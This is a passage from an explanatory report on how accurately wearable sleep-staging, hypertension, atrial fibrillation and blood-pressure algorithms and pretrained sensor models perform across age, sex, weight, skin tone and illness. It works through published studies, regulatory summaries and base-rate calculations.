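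A watch can't record brain waves, so a model has to infer the sleep stage from other signals, such as movement and heart rate. Movement suggests wakefulness. In deep sleep the heart usually slows and beats steadily, in time with slow breathing. In REM sleep the body is still, but the heart rate and breathing become irregular. Models therefore use heart rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, to separate stages that can't be distinguished by motion alone.

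Obstructive sleep apnoea, the most common form, disrupts this pattern. The airway closes and the heart slows. When breathing restarts, the heart speeds up, and the sleeper often jerks and wakes for a few seconds. If the heart rate swings between 55 and 75 beats per minute every 45 seconds, the swing may be larger than the usual difference between sleep stages, and a model could misclassify it as REM sleep or wakefulness.

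Other conditions remove information instead of adding a misleading pattern. Beta blockers blunt the rise in heart rate during brief awakenings, which makes them harder to detect. In atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, the time between beats varies almost at random in every sleep stage. Heart rate variability also decreases with age. These effects follow from physiology, but how much each one reduces a watch's accuracy is uncertain.

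Insomnia causes a simpler problem. When a person lies awake without moving for an hour, the motion data look like sleep, and only the heart signal can correct the error.

### Wearables tested on patients

Consumer devices have much room to improve at sleep staging, whoever wears them. *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices* (2025) compared the devices with polysomnography and found a kappa of 0.53 for the Apple Watch Series 8, about 0.4 for two Fitbits, 0.37 for the Whoop 4.0, and just over 0.2 for the Withings Scanwatch and Garmin Vivosmart 4. Two technicians scoring the same night typically reach about 0.75.

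Research devices can do better, even in patients. *Multi-Night Home Assessment of Total Sleep Time Misperception in Obstructive Sleep Apnea* used a wrist device with a green-light pulse sensor and an accelerometer. Its algorithm had previously reached a kappa of 0.64 in a large group of clinic patients with various sleep disorders, and it reached 0.65 in the study's own dataset. This is evidence that a wrist device can stage sleep reasonably well in people with apnoea, but each figure is an average over a whole sample, so accuracy could still differ between mild and severe cases.

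Accuracy also depends on how many stages the model must distinguish. The review *Photoplethysmography in Normal and Pathological Sleep* describes a model that used the pulse signal from an ordinary oximeter in 894 people with suspected apnoea. The model was 80% accurate with three categories (wakefulness, REM sleep and non-REM sleep), but 64% accurate with all five.

Even imperfect staging improved the diagnosis of apnoea in that study. The apnoea score counts disturbances per hour of sleep, but simple home tests that don't record brain waves have to divide by the length of the recording. Someone with 121 disturbances in 5 hours of sleep has a score of 24, but dividing by the 6.4 hours they spent in bed gives 19. The average score was 24.2 with polysomnography, 18.8 with a simulated home test and 23.3 when the three-category pulse model estimated sleep time. A model that mistakes an hour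 of quiet wakefulness for sleep will still make a person's apnoea look milder than it is.

Thirty-second segments also work poorly for apnoea, because a 10-second awakening usually disappears into a segment scored as sleep. *Assessment of obstructive sleep apnea-related sleep fragmentation utilizing deep learning-based sleep staging* trained pulse-based models on recordings from 2,149 people in Israel and 877 in Australia, then overlapped the segments to get a new estimate every 5 seconds. The rate of sleep interruptions was 1.7 times as high in people with the mildest apnoea as in people without apnoea, and 8.1 times as high in those with the most severe. The pulse signal evidently contains information about brief awakenings, but a test that uses only 30-second labels doesn't count their detection as correct and may count it as an error.

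Evidence on other illnesses comes from very small groups. *Smart Wearable EEG Devices*, a 2026 review, lists a test of a headband in 10 people with Parkinson's disease, with accuracy between 55% and 82%. The same company's headband had averaged 83.5% in a general validation. The headband reads brain waves, which avoids the problems with heart signals, so Parkinson's may make staging harder for other reasons. The two tests may also have differed in many ways besides the illness.

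### Separating age, sex and apnoea

People with severe apnoea tend to be older than people without it and are more likely to be men. Michal Bechny and colleagues developed a regression framework to separate the effects of age, sex and illness, and *SLEEPYLAND* (Dei Rossi, Metaldi and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 6,633 recordings from a hospital in Bern. The staging models were trained on up to 27,494 other recordings and used brain waves and eye movements, not wrist signals.

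Each recording gets a score called macro-F1. For each stage, F1 combines the share of the stage's segments that the model finds with the share of its labels for that stage that are right. Macro-F1 is the average over the five categories, so a rare stage counts as much as a common one. The regression then predicts the score from all the attributes at once. For the researchers' combined model, the equation is approximately

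log-odds of score = 1.12 + age effect − 0.06 if male − 0.05 × (apnoea score ÷ 10) − 0.02 × (leg movements per hour ÷ 10)

The log-odds of a score s is the natural logarithm of s ÷ (1 − s), and modelling it keeps predicted scores between 0 and 1. The age effect is a flexible curve because accuracy falls in both childhood and old age, and it is set to zero at age 50. The division by 10 is inferred from the size of the coefficients. If each disturbance per hour lowered the log-odds by 0.05, someone with 60 per hour would have an implausibly low expected score of 13%.

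The table applies the equation to 50-year-olds without abnormal leg movements.

| Person | Breathing disturbances per hour | Expected macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0 | 75.4% |
| Woman | 40 | 71.5% |
| Man | 0 | 74.3% |
| Man | 40 | 70.3% |

Severe apnoea lowers the score by about 4 points, and being male lowers it by about 1. Men in the sample averaged 8.6 more disturbances per hour than women. Age and leg movements aside, an unadjusted comparison of men and women would therefore show men scoring about 2 points lower, with roughly 0.8 of that due to apnoea. The regression can separate the two effects because the sample includes women with severe apnoea and men without it.

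The framework models the spread of scores as well as the average. Deep sleep, REM and N2 scores varied more as apnoea became more severe, so an average gap of 4 points understates the loss of accuracy for some patients. The framework also allows for complete failures. The fitted equation implies that the combined model scored zero for deep sleep in about 5% of recordings, meaning that no part of the recording was labelled deep sleep by both the model and the technician. But Dei Rossi and colleagues held the rate of these failures constant across patients, so the regression would not show whether they are more common in severe apnoea.

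For a 50-year-old woman, the combined model underestimated total sleep by 9 minutes without apnoea and by about 17 minutes at 40 disturbances per hour. The errors for individual stages were much larger but mostly cancelled out, so a patient could see a nearly correct total with a very misleading breakdown by stage. At 40 disturbances per hour, the model underestimated N1 by about 51 minutes and overestimated N2 by about the same amount. The paper's text describes N1 as overestimated, but its table gives a negative error, and only a negative error adds up with the other stages to the error in total sleep.

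The model had a worse F1 score for deep sleep in men than in women, but it underestimated men's deep sleep by less, 17 minutes compared with 23 for women. Dei Rossi and colleagues attribute the smaller error to men having less deep sleep, which leaves fewer minutes to miss. An audit that reported only the error in minutes would have made the model look better at staging deep sleep in men.

Combining several models raised accuracy but left these differences in place, and no type of neural network consistently reduced them. The training data included plenty of disordered sleep, so a shortage of patients is unlikely to be the main explanation for the apnoea gap. The remaining possible explanations are problems with the signal or the labels.

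### When the experts disagree

Five technicians from different centres scored every night in two public datasets, which makes it possible to examine the labels. The datasets contain 25 nights from healthy people and 55 from patients with obstructive apnoea. The table compares the average technician and the combined model with the technicians' consensus.

| | Healthy | Apnoea |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa, average technician | 0.80 | 0.77 |
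| Kappa, model | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Macro-F1, average technician | 78.6% | 72.7% |
| Macro-F1, model | 85.2% | 80.2% |
| Deep sleep F1, average technician | 78.5% | 56.9% |
| Deep sleep F1, model | 84.1% | 68.5% |

The technicians' macro-F1 was 5.9 points lower for the patients, and the model's was 5.0 points lower. The model was not trained on either dataset, yet in both groups it matched the consensus more closely than the best technician did.

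Less reliable labels can create an accuracy gap by themselves. Suppose a model has to choose between two stages and is right 85% of the time in everyone. The technician is right 90% of the time in healthy people and 80% in patients, and the two make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

healthy: 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 78%

apnoea: 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 71%

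The measured gap is 7 points, although the model is equally good for both groups. Most studies cannot detect this because they have only one technician's labels for each night. The model's gap remained when the reference was a consensus of five technicians, which should be more reliable, so one technician's mistakes do not fully explain it. Disturbed sleep may contain more segments that fit no stage well.

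The deep sleep score may also have fallen because people with apnoea have less deep sleep. A technician who finds 80% of deep sleep and wrongly labels 5% of everything else as deep would have an F1 of 0.80 if deep sleep made up 20% of the night. If it made up 5%, the same technician's F1 would drop to 0.58, because the false labels would outnumber the missed segments. These figures are invented, but the drop is close to the real one, from 78.5% to 56.9%. The technicians' score for wakefulness rose in the patients, from 84.3% to 90.8%, perhaps because the patients were awake for longer. Comparing each group's sensitivity and specificity for each stage would avoid most of this distortion.

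Ageing also affects the sleep-stage labels. Slow brain waves become smaller with age, and the standard rules count them towards deep sleep only above a fixed amplitude. The labels can therefore show less deep sleep in an older person even when their heartbeat and breathing still show much of the pattern that a watch associates with it.

### When frequent apnoea helped

By contrast, frequent apnoea helped the model tell sleep stages apart in Hypnos, a contactless monitor from 2024. Hypnos uses ultra-wideband radar, which sends out very short radio pulses and detects breathing movements from their echoes. Yfantidou and colleagues summarise the result but do not give the size of the difference between severe and mild cases.

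The disturbances probably helped because breathing pauses occur only during sleep and, in obstructive apnoea, tend to be frequent in REM and light sleep and rare in deep sleep. Suppose a model rates light and deep sleep as equally likely for a particular minute, and in someone with severe apnoea a disturbance occurs in 50% of light-sleep minutes and 10% of deep-sleep minutes. A disturbance in that minute would make light sleep five times as likely as deep sleep, raising its probability from 50% to 83%. The absence of a disturbance would raise the probability of deep sleep from 50% to 64%.

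In mild apnoea the shares might be 5% and 1%. A disturbance would be just as informative, but nearly every minute would have none, and a quiet minute would raise the probability of deep sleep to only 51%.

The network also used multi-task learning, or training on related tasks together. According to Yfantidou and colleagues, signals from people with severe apnoea provided extra guidance that helped correct its stage predictions. If severe cases were also common in the training data, mild cases would have been at a further disadvantage.

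A watch may not get the same benefit, because radar measures breathing itself, while a pulse sensor mostly measures the heart's reaction to it. Breathing disturbances probably add more noise than information for a model that uses brain waves, which already show the sleep stage fairly directly. The direction of the accuracy gap therefore depends on the sensor as well as the illness. It also depends on sorting patients correctly by severity, which is harder if oximeters undercount breathing disturbances in people with darker skin.

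Other radar studies have not resolved this question. *What radio waves tell us about sleep* reports 80.5% accuracy over 880 nights and equitable performance by race, sex and age, but this does not establish equal accuracy across levels of apnoea severity. In *Unobtrusive sleep health assessment using impulse radar*, a model reached a kappa of 0.63 in 47 older people. Only 18 of them had early Alzheimer's disease, too few for a precise comparison with the other 29. Yin, Ravindran and colleagues (2026) point out that a shortage of radar sleep recordings makes it hard to build models that work across different groups and homes. They use transfer learning, in which a network learns from one set of data before adapting to another.

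### Training on patients and flagging doubt

The simplest remedy is to include patients in the training data. *Current status and prospects of automatic sleep stages scoring* warns that a model trained only on healthy people will probably be less accurate in people with apnoea. For wrist devices, *A deep transfer learning approach for sleep stage classification* (2024) found that training on clinical recordings improved performance. Another option is to pretrain on unlabelled data, which *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness* (Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues, 2024) tested on data that included a sleep cohort. However, adding patients will not help much where a drug or an irregular heartbeat has removed the information about sleep stage from the signal.

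Software can also estimate how uncertain its sleep staging is. Dei Rossi and colleagues measured the uncertainty of their combined model's output and how much the outputs of its component models differed. When a segment on which technicians disagreed was compared with one on which they all agreed, these measures were higher for the disputed segment about 82% of the time. A sleep clinic could send such segments to a technician for review. A watch could only leave them blank or mark them as uncertain, which would probably affect more of the night for people with apnoea.

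## Smartwatch alerts for irregular heartbeat and high blood pressure

Many smartwatches can warn the wearer of a possible irregular heartbeat, and some can warn of high blood pressure. Both alerts rely on the pulse sensor, so anything that weakens or distorts the pulse could make them less accurate. Even if an alert were equally accurate for everyone, it would be more likely to be right in groups where the condition is more common. When Apple's hypertension alert goes off, the chance that the wearer has hypertension is about 47% for US adults under 30 and 81% for those aged 60 or over.

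In Apple's own test, the hypertension alert caught more cases in older and heavier people but also gave them more false alarms. The few heart-rhythm studies that report results by skin tone suggest that software misses more cases in people with dark skin, but the evidence comes from very few patients.

### What the watch reads and when it sends an alert

Irregular-rhythm alerts warn of possible atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that greatly increases the risk of stroke and often comes and goes without symptoms. The software needs only the timing of the pulse waves. An Apple Watch periodically records the pulse for about a minute while the wearer is still, and checks more often after an irregular recording. It sends an alert if five out of six consecutive recordings within 48 hours are irregular. This rule prevents many false alarms, but the watch can easily miss an episode that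 lasts only a few minutes.

High blood pressure doesn't make the pulse irregular, so a hypertension alert needs other information from the signal. Apple (2025) describes a system that records 60 seconds of pulse about every two hours when the wearer is sitting still. A neural network trained on unlabelled recordings reduces each 60-second recording to a set of features. Simpler models, trained on recordings paired with home blood pressure readings, turn these features into a risk score. The software discards scores from sleep and averages the rest over 30 days. The watch sends an alert if the average is above a threshold, but it never displays a blood pressure reading. Apple chose a threshold that keeps false alarms rare, so the system misses more cases.

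The feature is for people aged 22 or over who have never been diagnosed with hypertension and are not pregnant. It is not meant to show whether treatment is working.

### How Apple tested the hypertension alert

Apple enrolled 2,229 people without a diagnosis of hypertension. They wore the watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure at home with an upper-arm cuff, morning and night. Hypertension meant an average of at least 130 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) systolic, the pressure when the heart contracts, or at least 80 mmHg diastolic, the pressure between beats.

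The analysis covered 1,863 people. The watch alerted 241 of the 585 with hypertension (41.2% sensitivity) and 99 of the 1,278 without it (92.3% specificity). The targets were only 30% for sensitivity and 90% for specificity, according to the *Review Summary* (2026) by PMDA, the Japanese regulator that approved the feature in November 2025.

Sensitivity was 29.6% for stage 1 hypertension, the milder form, and 53.7% for stage 2. A group with more severe hypertension will therefore have a higher overall sensitivity than another group, even if the watch works equally well in both groups at each stage. If stage 2 makes up 70% of cases in one group and 30% in another, the expected sensitivities are 46% and 37%. More than half of the false alarms (53 of 99) went to people whose blood pressure was above normal but below the threshold for hypertension.

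People with dark skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI) made up 15.1% of those enrolled but 12.2% of those analysed, which implies that the analysis left out about a third of them, compared with about one in seven of the others. Apple excluded people for too little watch data, too few cuff readings or major breaches of the protocol, but it does not break these exclusions down by skin tone. The sensor was probably not the main reason overall, because PMDA counts only 83 people with cuff readings but too little watch data. The percentages may also be unreliable, because the same table implies that Apple enrolled 961 women and analysed 1,015, which is impossible.

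### Accuracy by age, weight and skin tone

The clearance summary published by the FDA (2025) compares groups using ratios. For example, a sensitivity ratio of 0.69 for people under 60 means sensitivity was 69% as high in them as in older people. The ratios are adjusted for age, sex, BMI, race and blood pressure. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and a range that includes 1 is compatible with no difference.

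| Groups compared | Sensitivity ratio | Specificity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 ÷ 60 or over | 0.69 (0.55 to 0.85) | 1.09 (1.04 to 1.15) |
| Women ÷ men | 0.93 (0.77 to 1.12) | 0.97 (0.93 to 1.03) |
| Not White ÷ White | 0.87 (0.69 to 1.10) | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.07) |
| Not Black ÷ Black | 1.20 (0.93 to 1.54) | 0.97 (0.93 to 1.00) |
| Not Asian ÷ Asian | 1.42 (0.86 to 2.35) | 1.00 (0.97 to 1.04) |
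| Hispanic ÷ not Hispanic | 1.41 (1.07 to 1.88) | 1.02 (0.97 to 1.06) |
| BMI 30 or less ÷ over 30 | 0.67 (0.55 to 0.81) | 1.06 (1.02 to 1.11) |
| Skin types I–IV ÷ V–VI | 1.11 (0.84 to 1.47) | 0.98 (0.93 to 1.02) |

Neither Apple nor the FDA gives the sensitivity or specificity for each group, but a rough estimate is possible. If half the people with hypertension had a BMI over 30, the sensitivity would be about 49% in heavier people and 33% in the rest. If 30% of the people without hypertension had a BMI over 30, the specificity would be about 89% in heavier people and 94% in the rest. Although the specificity ratio is only 1.06, false alarms would be nearly twice as common in heavier people (11% compared with 6%).

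The alert missed fewer cases in heavier people, even though body fat weakens the optical signal. Apple suggests that older and heavier people may have more advanced disease or riskier blood vessels. More severe hypertension is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the ratios are adjusted for blood pressure. The pulse features probably also reflect age and weight, which would give an older or heavier person a higher score than a younger or lighter person with the same blood pressure. With a single threshold, higher scores produce more correct alerts and more false ones, which is the pattern in the table.

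The FDA summary calls these differences clinically acceptable because older and heavier people are at higher risk. That reasoning is reasonable for those groups, but the alert works least well for younger and leaner people with hypertension, who may have less reason to suspect they have it.

The summary reports no clinically meaningful difference by skin tone, but the data don't rule one out. Sensitivity was an estimated 10% lower in people with skin types V and VI, with an interval from 32% lower to 19% higher. Apple and the FDA describe the results for Asian participants as "on par" with the others after adjustment, although the adjusted estimate of sensitivity for this group was about 30% lower, with a very wide interval. The higher sensitivity in Hispanic participants was statistically significant, but neither document explains it. It could easily be a chance result, since the table contains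 16 ratios.

Apple has published less for other features. Yfantidou and colleagues point out that its white paper on cardio fitness estimates did not report participants' race or compare accuracy between demographic groups. For the hypertension alert, Apple reports how many people at each stage of the disease received it, such as 90 of 304 at stage 1. If Apple also published these counts for each age, weight and skin-tone group, most of the estimates above would be unnecessary.

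### What an alert means at different base rates

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alert is right. It combines the alert's accuracy with the prevalence, or base rate, which is the share of people in the group who have the condition:

chance of hypertension after an alert = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The top line is the share of people who get a correct alert, and the bottom line is the share who get any alert. About 14% of eligible US adults under 30 have undiagnosed hypertension, compared with 45% of those aged 60 or over. With Apple's overall sensitivity and specificity, the results are

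under 30: (0.412 × 0.14) ÷ (0.412 × 0.14 + 0.077 × 0.86) = 47%

60 or over: (0.412 × 0.45) ÷ (0.412 × 0.45 + 0.077 × 0.55) = 81%

The chance of hypertension without an alert depends on the cases the watch misses:

60 or over: (0.588 × 0.45) ÷ (0.588 × 0.45 + 0.923 × 0.55) = 34%

These prevalences come from an analysis that Jordana Cohen and colleagues published in *JAMA* in February 2026. They applied Apple's figures to national health survey data from 3,983 people, who represented 127 million US adults eligible to use the feature. The University of Utah's *Can smartwatches guard against hypertension?* gives the results by age and race. HCPLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance* gives the overall predictive values, which imply a prevalence of about 29%.

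| Group | Chance of hypertension before using the watch | After an alert | With no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible adults | 29% | 69% | 21% |
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 or over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Hispanic | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Black (non-Hispanic) | 36% | 75% | 26% |

An older person who gets no alert is still more than twice as likely to have hypertension as a person under 30 who has never worn the watch. To bring the older person's risk down to 10%, the watch, at its current specificity, would have to detect about 87% of cases instead of 41%.

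The analysis assumes that the alert is equally accurate in every group, which the FDA ratios contradict. The ratios for age imply a sensitivity of roughly 52% and a specificity of roughly 86% in people aged 60 or over, compared with roughly 36% and 94% in people under 30. With these values, an alert would be right 75% of the time in the older group and 49% in the younger one. The difference is smaller than in the table, but base rates still account for most of it. According to The Independent's *Warning issued over Apple Watch blood pressure alert*, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Apple's estimates may not fully capture how the device performs.

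A second month without an alert should be only slightly more reassuring than the first. In a two-year Apple study of 187 people without hypertension, specificity across six separate 30-day periods was 86.4%. If false alarms occurred at random, with a 92.3% chance of avoiding one in each period, only about 62% of people would get through all six without one. The same people probably tend to score high or low every month, so someone whose hypertension is missed one month would probably be more likely to be missed the next.

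Apple tells users that they may have hypertension even if they get no alert. Adam Bress, the senior author of the *JAMA* analysis, recommends that doctors follow up an alert with a careful cuff measurement and consider further readings outside the clinic. The harder problem is people who skip a blood pressure check because they got no alert. A message that took age into account could help, since getting no alert means something quite different at 25 than at 65. The FDA has approved a plan that lets Apple add demographic information to the model without a new application if tests show that the new version is no worse than the original.

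### How often irregular-rhythm alerts are right

The largest studies of rhythm alerts measured how often the alerts were right, but not how many cases the watches missed. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* summarises the Apple Heart Study, which monitored 419,297 people without known atrial fibrillation for a median of about four months. The watch alerted 2,161 of them, or 0.52%. Researchers mailed these people an ECG patch, and 34% of the 450 who returned usable recordings had atrial fibrillation while wearing it.

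The same study's more widely quoted figure is 84%, which is how often the patch showed atrial fibrillation when the watch sent another alert to someone wearing the patch. *Accuracy of the Apple watch for detection of AF* gives equivalent figures of 98.2% for Fitbit and 91.6% for Huawei. The 84% comes from people who had already received one alert, so atrial fibrillation was far more common among them than among ordinary wearers. A first alert in a healthy 30-year-old is probably right less often. The 34% may be too low for a first alert, because the fibrillation that caused the alert could have stopped before the patch arrived.

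Only people who received an alert got a patch, so these studies cannot measure sensitivity in any group. *What’s the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* describes smartwatch sensitivity in different populations as unknown.

The Apple Heart Study confirmed atrial fibrillation in 35% of people aged 65 or over who got an alert, almost the same as the 34% overall. But atrial fibrillation is much more common in older people, so their alerts should be right more often. Suppose that 0.2% of younger people and 2% of older people have it, and that in both groups the watch detects half of all cases and wrongly alerts 0.2% of everyone else. Alerts would be right 33% of the time in the younger group and 84% in the older one. Similar results at different ages could therefore mean that older people get more false alarms, possibly because extra heartbeats, which also make the pulse irregular,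 become more common with age. The delay between the alert and the patch could also have hidden a real difference in how often the alerts were right.

Some warnings about false alarms seem too pessimistic for irregular heartbeat alerts. *Ethics of Wearable-Based Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Detection* (Eversdijk, Habibović and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that screening 10 million people for atrial fibrillation would produce a million false positives. At the Apple Heart Study's rate, 10 million people would receive only 52,000 alerts in four months, including correct ones.

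Frequent testing with a more easily triggered device can produce far more false alarms. *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts* followed 3,820 Japanese adults with hypertension, all about 60 or older, who used a home ECG monitor for three months. The monitor reported possible atrial fibrillation in 1,700 of them, but doctors who checked the recordings confirmed it in only 220 (13%), although the device used an ECG and the group was at high risk.

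### Rhythm alerts and existing illness

Heart disease affects how common atrial fibrillation is and the kind of episode the watch has to detect. *Accuracy of the Apple watch for detection of AF* tested the Apple alert in people already diagnosed with atrial fibrillation and found few false alarms but only modest sensitivity. Apple does not intend the alert for this group, though they increasingly use it to monitor themselves.

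In *Accuracy, Usability, and Adherence of Smartwatches for Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, older stroke survivors wore a research smartwatch system and an ECG patch for 14 days. The watch identified three of the five people with atrial fibrillation and correctly ruled it out in 76 of the 80 without it. With only five cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. The episodes were also short, all under 30 minutes.

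These results seem to conflict with *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2025 meta-analysis that found a pooled sensitivity of 94.8%. Sensitivity ranged from 66% for Fitbit to 99% for Amazfit, so the average is a poor guide to any one watch. Recognising fibrillation in a recording is also easier than catching a person's occasional episodes, because even a watch that classifies every recording correctly will miss someone whose heart is beating regularly each time it checks.

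### Rhythm alerts and skin tone

Li, Luo and Zhang examined 130 clinical studies of pulse-based detection of atrial fibrillation and found only two that reported results separately by race or skin tone. In one of them, which had 111 participants, sensitivity was 67.5% in Black participants and 97.2% in White participants.

The other was the Fitbit study of 455,699 people. After an irregular-rhythm detection, researchers confirmed atrial fibrillation in 4 of 180 Black participants (2.2%) and 293 of 3,812 White participants (7.7%). *Race Correction and Algorithmic Bias in Atrial Fibrillation Wearable Technologies* reports that the Fitbit patch found atrial fibrillation in 32% of people who had received an alert, so the much lower figures by race probably include many people who never completed a patch test. Black participants may have received more false alarms, but the gap could also appear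 with an equally accurate watch if they were less likely to complete a patch test or less likely to have atrial fibrillation.

Other studies recruited too few people with dark skin to compare accuracy across skin tones. *Validation of an algorithm for continuous monitoring of atrial fibrillation* (2021) tested a Samsung watch against a 28-day ECG patch in 204 people during daily life, but 88.7% were White. About 23 people were of other races, and only some of those would have had atrial fibrillation. In *High Specificity Wearable Device With Photoplethysmography and Six-Lead Electrocardiography*, every participant was White.

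The most detailed results come from FibriCheck, an app that reads the pulse from a fingertip held against a phone camera. In *Fibricheck detection capabilities for atrial fibrillation (FDA–AF)*, Sollee, Cheema and colleagues (2025) tested the app on 236 heart patients, who each recorded their pulse on ten phones. A trained technician reviewed the recordings without seeing the software's result.

| Group | Sensitivity, software alone | Sensitivity with technician review |
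|---|---|---|
| Pale skin (types I–II) | 97.6% | 99.3% |
| Medium skin (types III–IV) | 100% | 100% |
| Dark skin (types V–VI) | 79.6% | 93.8% |
| BMI under 30 | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| BMI 30 or more | 93.7% | 98.8% |
| No heart failure | 96.5% | 99.5% |
| Heart failure | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| No previous stroke | 97.4% | 99.2% |
| Previous stroke | 89.9% | 97.4% |

The 18-point gap between dark and pale skin is large but comes from very few people. Thirty-two participants had dark skin, and judging by the percentages, the software found atrial fibrillation in 39 of 49 recordings from this group. At ten recordings each, those 49 came from about five patients. If the software failed on all ten recordings from one of them, that patient would account for every miss. The published confidence interval of 66% to 90% was calculated as if the recordings came from 49 different people, so the real uncertainty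 is greater.

The technician, looking at the same recordings, recognised most of the cases that the software had missed in people with dark skin, so the information was still in the signal. Better software or more training data from people with dark skin might close much of the gap without a new sensor. However, a fingertip pressed against a phone gives a stronger pulse signal than a wrist, so a watch may lose information that the phone keeps.

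Technician review also lowered overall specificity from 99.3% to 98.7%. Even a small increase in false alarms makes positive results less reliable when most of the people tested are healthy. In a population where 6% have atrial fibrillation, Sollee and colleagues calculated that the chance of a positive result being right would fall from 90% to 83%.

### Estimating blood pressure without a cuff

Some watches display a blood pressure reading rather than just an alert. Jamieson, Chico and colleagues (2025) report in *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* that Samsung offers this in some regions, but the wearer must calibrate the watch periodically with an ordinary cuff.

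Blood pressure and arterial stiffness both affect how fast the pulse travels and the shape of its wave, so a person with stiff arteries and normal pressure can produce much the same wave as a person with supple arteries and high pressure. Long-standing hypertension stiffens the arteries, so the people who most need an accurate reading may be the hardest to measure. Extra tissue over the artery weakens the pulse signal and makes the details of the wave harder to measure.

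Calibration gives the watch a known starting point. In a simple version,

displayed pressure = cuff reading + slope × change in the pulse signal since calibration

The slope converts a change in the signal into a change in pressure. If the watch uses the same slope for everyone, calibration corrects the starting level but not how far the reading moves when pressure changes. Suppose the watch assumes 1 mmHg for each unit of signal, but in someone with stiff arteries each unit represents 2 mmHg. The person calibrates the watch at 150 mmHg and starts treatment, which lowers their pressure to 130. The signal falls by 10 units, so the watch displays 140. The reading is now 10 mmHg too high, and the treatment appears half as effective as it was.

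Calibration doesn't remove the noise from a weak signal either. If the pulse measurement is wrong during calibration, the error affects every reading until the next calibration.

*Smartwatch-Based Blood Pressure Measurement Demonstrates Insufficient Accuracy* compared a calibrated Samsung watch with a 24-hour cuff monitor in cardiology patients. According to the review *Smartwatches in healthcare medicine*, the study included 40 patients, and the watch read too high when pressure was below 140 mmHg and too low when it was above. This pattern would be expected if the watch's readings changed too little as actual pressure changed, and so stayed too close to the calibration value.

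For daytime hypertension, the watch had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 41%. The predictive values imply that about 45% of the patients had hypertension, and a high reading raised that probability only to 54%. The review gives a higher sensitivity and specificity, 84.6% and 88.9%, but these apply only to diastolic pressure, at a cut-off chosen to fit the same patients' data.

It is still uncertain whether calibration removes the accuracy gap between groups. Forty patients are too few to compare heavier people with leaner ones, or stiff arteries with supple ones. A short test can also make calibration look better than it is. If a person's pressure stays at 150 mmHg all week, a watch could be accurate just by repeating the cuff reading, without using its sensor. A fair test would run for weeks after calibration, include people whose pressure changes, and check in each group whether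 the watch is more accurate than the old cuff reading.

Fitting the slope to each person might help more than correcting only the starting level. This would require cuff readings at two or more clearly different pressures, which are hard to produce on demand. Exercise raises blood pressure, but it also widens the small vessels in the skin, so a slope measured after climbing stairs may not apply when the same person is sitting at a desk.

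## Large pretrained sensor models

Most of the models described so far learned one task from one set of labelled recordings. Developers now often train one large model on unlabelled recordings, then adapt it to many tasks, from measuring heart rate to detecting diabetes. A pretrained model could reduce bias by learning from far more people, or it could carry the same bias into every task. Few published comparisons between groups exist, and they mostly cover sex and age. They don't show that pretraining makes accuracy equal. In one comparison, pretraining made an infection detector much more accurate for White participants but barely more accurate for Black participants.

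### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Wearables produce huge amounts of data, but labels such as a diagnosis or a blood test are scarce. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SensorFM, a Google model trained on up to ten weeks of Fitbit and Pixel Watch data from each of 5 million people. The researchers had labelled data for only 13,985 others. Their hypertension data covered 360 people, about 85 of whom had the condition.

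Pretraining lets a model learn from sensor data without labels. SensorFM receives a day of data as 34 measurements per minute, including heart rate, steps and skin temperature, and learns to fill in parts of the day that have been hidden. To predict a hidden heart rate from movement recorded around the same time, the model has to learn how the two are related. The Apple model in *Beyond Sensor Data*, pretrained on hourly data from about 162,000 people, learned instead to produce similar representations for two weeks from the same person and different ones for weeks from different people.

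Both exercises produce an embedding, which is a list of numbers that summarises a recording. Developers then train a small model, called a head, to turn the embedding into an output. The simplest head multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results:

output = w₁ × z₁ + w₂ × z₂ + … + constant

The z values are the embedding, and the head learns the w values from the labelled data. Developers can freeze the large model and train only the head, or they can fine-tune the whole model by continuing to train it on the labelled data.

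*Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment* (Kataria, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared models pretrained on pulse recordings with models pretrained on general data such as traffic and electricity use. The pulse models had an advantage mainly when their pretrained weights were frozen, and fine-tuning the whole model narrowed it. Any bias from pretraining is therefore probably also strongest in frozen models, and both Google and Apple used theirs frozen.

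### How a shared model can spread or reduce bias

An embedding leaves out some of the original data. Apple's researchers tried to recover each measurement's weekly average from their model's embedding. They could explain 94% of the variation in resting heart rate but none in blood oxygen. A head that receives only this embedding can't use a person's average blood oxygen, however many labelled recordings it learns from. If a lost measurement matters mainly for people with one illness, predictions will be less accurate for them in every task that needs it.

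Data cleaning before pretraining can also make a model less accurate for some people. SensorFM's software caps two measures of heart rate variability at 125 milliseconds, ignores variability when fewer than 20% of the intervals between beats are valid, and drops days with more than 80% of the data missing. These rules remove a lot of noise, but atrial fibrillation can push variability above the cap, and people with a weak pulse signal probably lose more data to the other two rules. Any resulting loss of accuracy could affect all 35 tasks on which Google tested the model.

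The main argument that pretraining reduces bias is that it draws on data from so many people. SensorFM's pretraining data included 1.4 million people with a BMI of 30 or more and about 104,000 people aged 80 or over, so even fairly unusual patterns should appear many times. However, the labelled data included only 19 people aged 80 or over. The model may summarise an 85-year-old's day well, but the heads that make predictions from that summary were trained on almost nobody of that age, and 19 people are too few to measure the error.

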